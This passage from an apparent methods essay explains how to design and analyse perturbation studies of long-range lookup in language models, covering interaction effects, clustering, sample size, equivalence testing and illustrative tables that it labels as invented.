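| Perplexity | None | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Perplexity | Low-frequency | 8.08 | 8.08 |

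The full design distinguishes the two models, although both seem to have long-range dimensions. Each cell below gives the average drop in the answer's log-probability, in nats, followed by the accuracy after the perturbation.

**Model A (invented)**

| Dimensions zeroed | Code, near | Code, far | Cleaning day, near | Cleaning day, far | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (81%) | 0 (80%) | 0 (79%) | 0 (80%) | 0 (98%) |
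| Low-frequency | 0.10 (79%) | 1.90 (24%) | 0.12 (77%) | 1.70 (27%) | 0.02 (98%) |
| High-frequency, matched | 0.25 (75%) | 0.30 (74%) | 0.30 (72%) | 0.33 (72%) | 0.03 (97%) |
| Random, matched | 0.22 (76%) | 0.29 (74%) | 0.24 (74%) | 0.30 (73%) | 0.03 (97%) |

**Model B (invented)**

| Dimensions zeroed | Code, near | Code, far | Cleaning day, near | Cleaning day, far | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
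| None | 0 (81%) | 0 (80%) | 0 (79%) | 0 (80%) | 0 (98%) |
| Low-frequency | 1.80 (26%) | 1.90 (24%) | 1.65 (28%) | 1.75 (26%) | 0.02 (98%) |
| High-frequency, matched | 0.25 (75%) | 0.30 (74%) | 0.30 (72%) | 0.33 (72%) | 0.03 (97%) |
| Random, matched | 0.22 (76%) | 0.29 (74%) | 0.24 (74%) | 0.30 (73%) | 0.03 (97%) |

Model A has lost distant lookup and little else, while Model B has lost both nearby and distant lookup. The usual comparison doesn't reveal this difference because it includes no nearby lookup task and because perplexity averages the damage over all tokens.

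### The interaction of band and distance

The claim that low-frequency dimensions matter more at long distances is a claim about an interaction, so the study should estimate that interaction directly. Let $\ell_i(D,B)$ be the log-probability of the correct answer for text $i$ at distance $D$ after perturbing band $B$. For each text,

$$I_i=\big[\ell_i(\text{near},\text{low})-\ell_i(\text{far},\text{low})\big]-\big[\ell_i(\text{near},\text{high})-\ell_i(\text{far},\text{high})\big].$$

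The unperturbed scores cancel out, so the same number follows from the falls in the tables. For codes, the averages are

$$\bar I_A=(1.90-0.10)-(0.30-0.25)=1.75,$$
$$\bar I_B=(1.90-1.80)-(0.30-0.25)=0.05.$$

For cleaning days they are 1.55 and 0.07, so Model A's problem with distance isn't limited to copying.

Researchers often test each task separately and conclude that the tasks differ because one effect is significant and the other is not. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* gives a well-known example. Oxytocin had a significant effect on a game of trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but no significant effect on a control game without trust (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin affects trust specifically, but they had not tested the difference between the two effects. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"* shows why that matters with a made-up example. One drug improves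 performance by 25 seconds and another by 10 seconds, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15 seconds with a standard error of about 14, which is weak evidence that the first drug is better.

Evidence for such a difference is often much weaker than evidence for either effect. In Huang's study, zeroing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word in a copying task by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But the effect on copying exceeded the effect on arithmetic by only 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), and by 0.056 nats in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads' specificity to copying isn't robust. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two tasks started from very different log-probabilities.

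A positive interaction $\bar I$ can also be misleading, because it would appear even if zeroing the slow dimensions did nothing and zeroing the fast ones harmed only nearby lookup. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a similar difference that was positive in some tasks mainly because the control perturbation did harm. Reporting all four cells shows which perturbation did the harm and on which task.

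The result should also survive a change of scale. In Model A, low-frequency zeroing does less harm than high-frequency zeroing to near questions and more harm to far ones. If the difference on near questions is larger than its error, no rescaling can remove this reversal. The dose curves also allow a comparison at equal damage, like the one suggested earlier for Bayram's dose series. The researcher finds the dose of high-frequency zeroing that does the same harm to near questions as low-frequency zeroing does, then compares the far questions:

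| Invented results for codes | Fall, near | Fall, far |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 32 low-frequency dimensions | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Model A, 32 high-frequency dimensions | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Model B, 32 low-frequency dimensions | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Model B, 88 high-frequency dimensions | 1.80 | 2.00 |

In Model B, the two perturbations also harm performance on far questions roughly equally, as expected if near and far questions rely on a single shared ability, but in Model A they don't. This comparison holds on any scale, provided the near scores are not at the ceiling or floor.

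### Pairing, clustering and sample size

Each text receives all the questions and perturbations, so the researcher can reduce it to a single number $I_i$ and analyse those numbers. This pairing removes much of the noise, because a text that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. If each of the four scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma=2$ nats and any two have a correlation of $\rho=0.64$, then

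$$\text{SD}(I_i)=2\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}=2.4\ \text{nats}.$$

With 400 texts, the standard error of $\bar I$ is $2.4/\sqrt{400}=0.12$. If every condition used different texts, the standard deviation would be 4.0, and the same precision would take 2.8 times as many texts per condition.

Texts from the same book are not independent either. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test, DROP, too small by a factor of three. If the 400 texts are four from each of 100 books, and values of $I_i$ from the same book have a correlation of 0.2, the variance increases by a factor of $1+3\times0.2=1.6$ and the standard error rises to 0.15. The 95% confidence interval is then 1.46 to 2.04 for Model A and −0.24 to 0.34 for Model B. A bootstrap that resamples whole books makes the same kind of correction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*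 (2026) does this by resampling whole questions, each with five conversations.

To plan the study, the researcher decides on the smallest interaction worth detecting, $\delta$. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level, the number of independent texts is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\text{SD}(I_i)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting an interaction of 0.5 nats would take about 181 independent texts, or 289 with the clustering above. Detecting one of 0.3 nats would take about 800 with the same clustering. The standard deviation for this calculation can be estimated from the texts used to choose the dose. One interaction at one dose should be declared in advance as the main test, and tests of the other combinations should be corrected for multiple comparisons.

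### Showing that nearby lookup is spared

A non-significant effect on near questions doesn't show that the perturbation left them unaffected. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that about 81% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant effect may have misread it as no effect.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as some margin in either direction, and tries to reject it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests, one against the upper limit and one against the lower. At the 5% level, the researcher can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval is entirely between those limits.

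Suppose the margin is 0.20 nats, which means that the answer keeps at least 82% of its former probability. In Model A, the near score for codes falls by 0.10 nats. What the researcher may conclude depends on the number of texts:

| Texts | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.23 | No | No |

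With 400 texts, the perturbation detectably harms nearby lookup, but by less than the margin. A researcher who used only 100 texts might report "no significant effect" when there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models and found that five were equivalent within 0.02 nats of loss and all ten within 0.03. The researcher should therefore fix the margin before seeing the results. A reasonable margin is the change caused by something researchers already accept as harmless, such as storing the weights in 8 bits. If the margin comes from the data instead, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends claiming only that the study excludes effects of that size or larger. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model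 was as good as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

Showing that two accuracies are equivalent usually takes more prompts. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 math problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the problems had different outcomes. By Singh's formula, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. That number seems too low to me, because the formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two one-sided tests. If the true difference is zero, 2,730 problems would give about a 60% chance of showing equivalence, instead of the intended 80%. Lakens's formula accounts for both tests and gives about 3,780 problems.

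### From results to claims

An interaction shows where the damage appears but not how it arises. Freezing the same pairs would help show whether distant lookup needs their rotation or only their content. The method of Du and colleagues, which removes a pair's contribution only beyond a chosen distance, could also help. In Model A, the researcher could remove the slow pairs' contributions from tokens more than 1,000 positions back and, in a separate test, from tokens within 1,000 positions. If the first change breaks distant lookup, the pairs had been raising the distant entry's score. If only the second does, they had been lowering the scores of nearby distractors.

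Even the full design doesn't show what a set of dimensions normally does. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the results of such damage as a stress test of the whole model, and recalls that Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits in 1993 in a network without separate modules. With those limits, each pattern supports at most the following claim:

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
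|---|---|
| Distant passkey retrieval falls and perplexity barely changes, with no other tasks | At this dose, this retrieval task needs something in the perturbed dimensions |
| Near and far questions of both kinds fall about equally, and Japan is spared (Model B) | The perturbation harms lookup in the context, and any extra effect of distance is smaller than the interval allows |
| Codes fall at both distances, and cleaning days are spared | The perturbation harms the copying of arbitrary strings |
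| Far questions fall more than near ones, but matched perturbations of other bands do the same | Distant lookup is more fragile, and the band isn't special |
| The interaction appears at one dose and vanishes or reverses at others | The tasks fail at different doses, and the evidence for a role of distance is weak |
| The interaction appears for codes only, and survives the scale and dose checks | Distant copying depends more on this band than nearby copying does |
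| The interaction appears for both operations, survives those checks, and near questions stay within the margin (Model A) | In this model and at these distances, distant lookup depends on this band much more than nearby lookup does |
| The same, and high-frequency zeroing harms near questions more than far ones | Near and far lookup differ in at least one requirement, though not necessarily in mechanism |
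| The interval for the interaction includes both zero and effects worth detecting | None, and the study needs more texts |

### A version for a small budget

A smaller study could use a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on a single 24 GB graphics card, as Bayram did. It would use 200 texts of 4,096 tokens, each from a different book, with the far entries 3,000 tokens from the question. Dropping the cleaning days would leave three questions: near code, far code and Japan. Each question would be tested on the unperturbed model and with three bands perturbed at three doses each, giving 30 combinations of question and condition per text.

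The method that needs the least compute is to zero the query coordinates only while the model processes the question and answer. The unperturbed model reads each text once and stores its keys and values, which all 30 combinations can share. In total, the model reads about 820,000 tokens of text and processes 6,000 short questions with their answers. With the standard deviation assumed above, the study could detect an interaction of about 0.5 nats. The study would miss any damage the perturbation would do while the model reads the text, such as to its ability to connect a locker number with the code beside it. Repeating the main dose on 50 texts with the perturbation active throughout would give a rough check for such damage.

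The analysis needs only the average of 200 values of $I_i$ and its standard error. If several texts come from the same book, the standard error should be clustered by book. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do this, as well as power calculations and corrections for multiple comparisons. A researcher who can add only one condition to an existing passkey study should move the passkey to within 50 tokens of the question and repeat the same perturbations.
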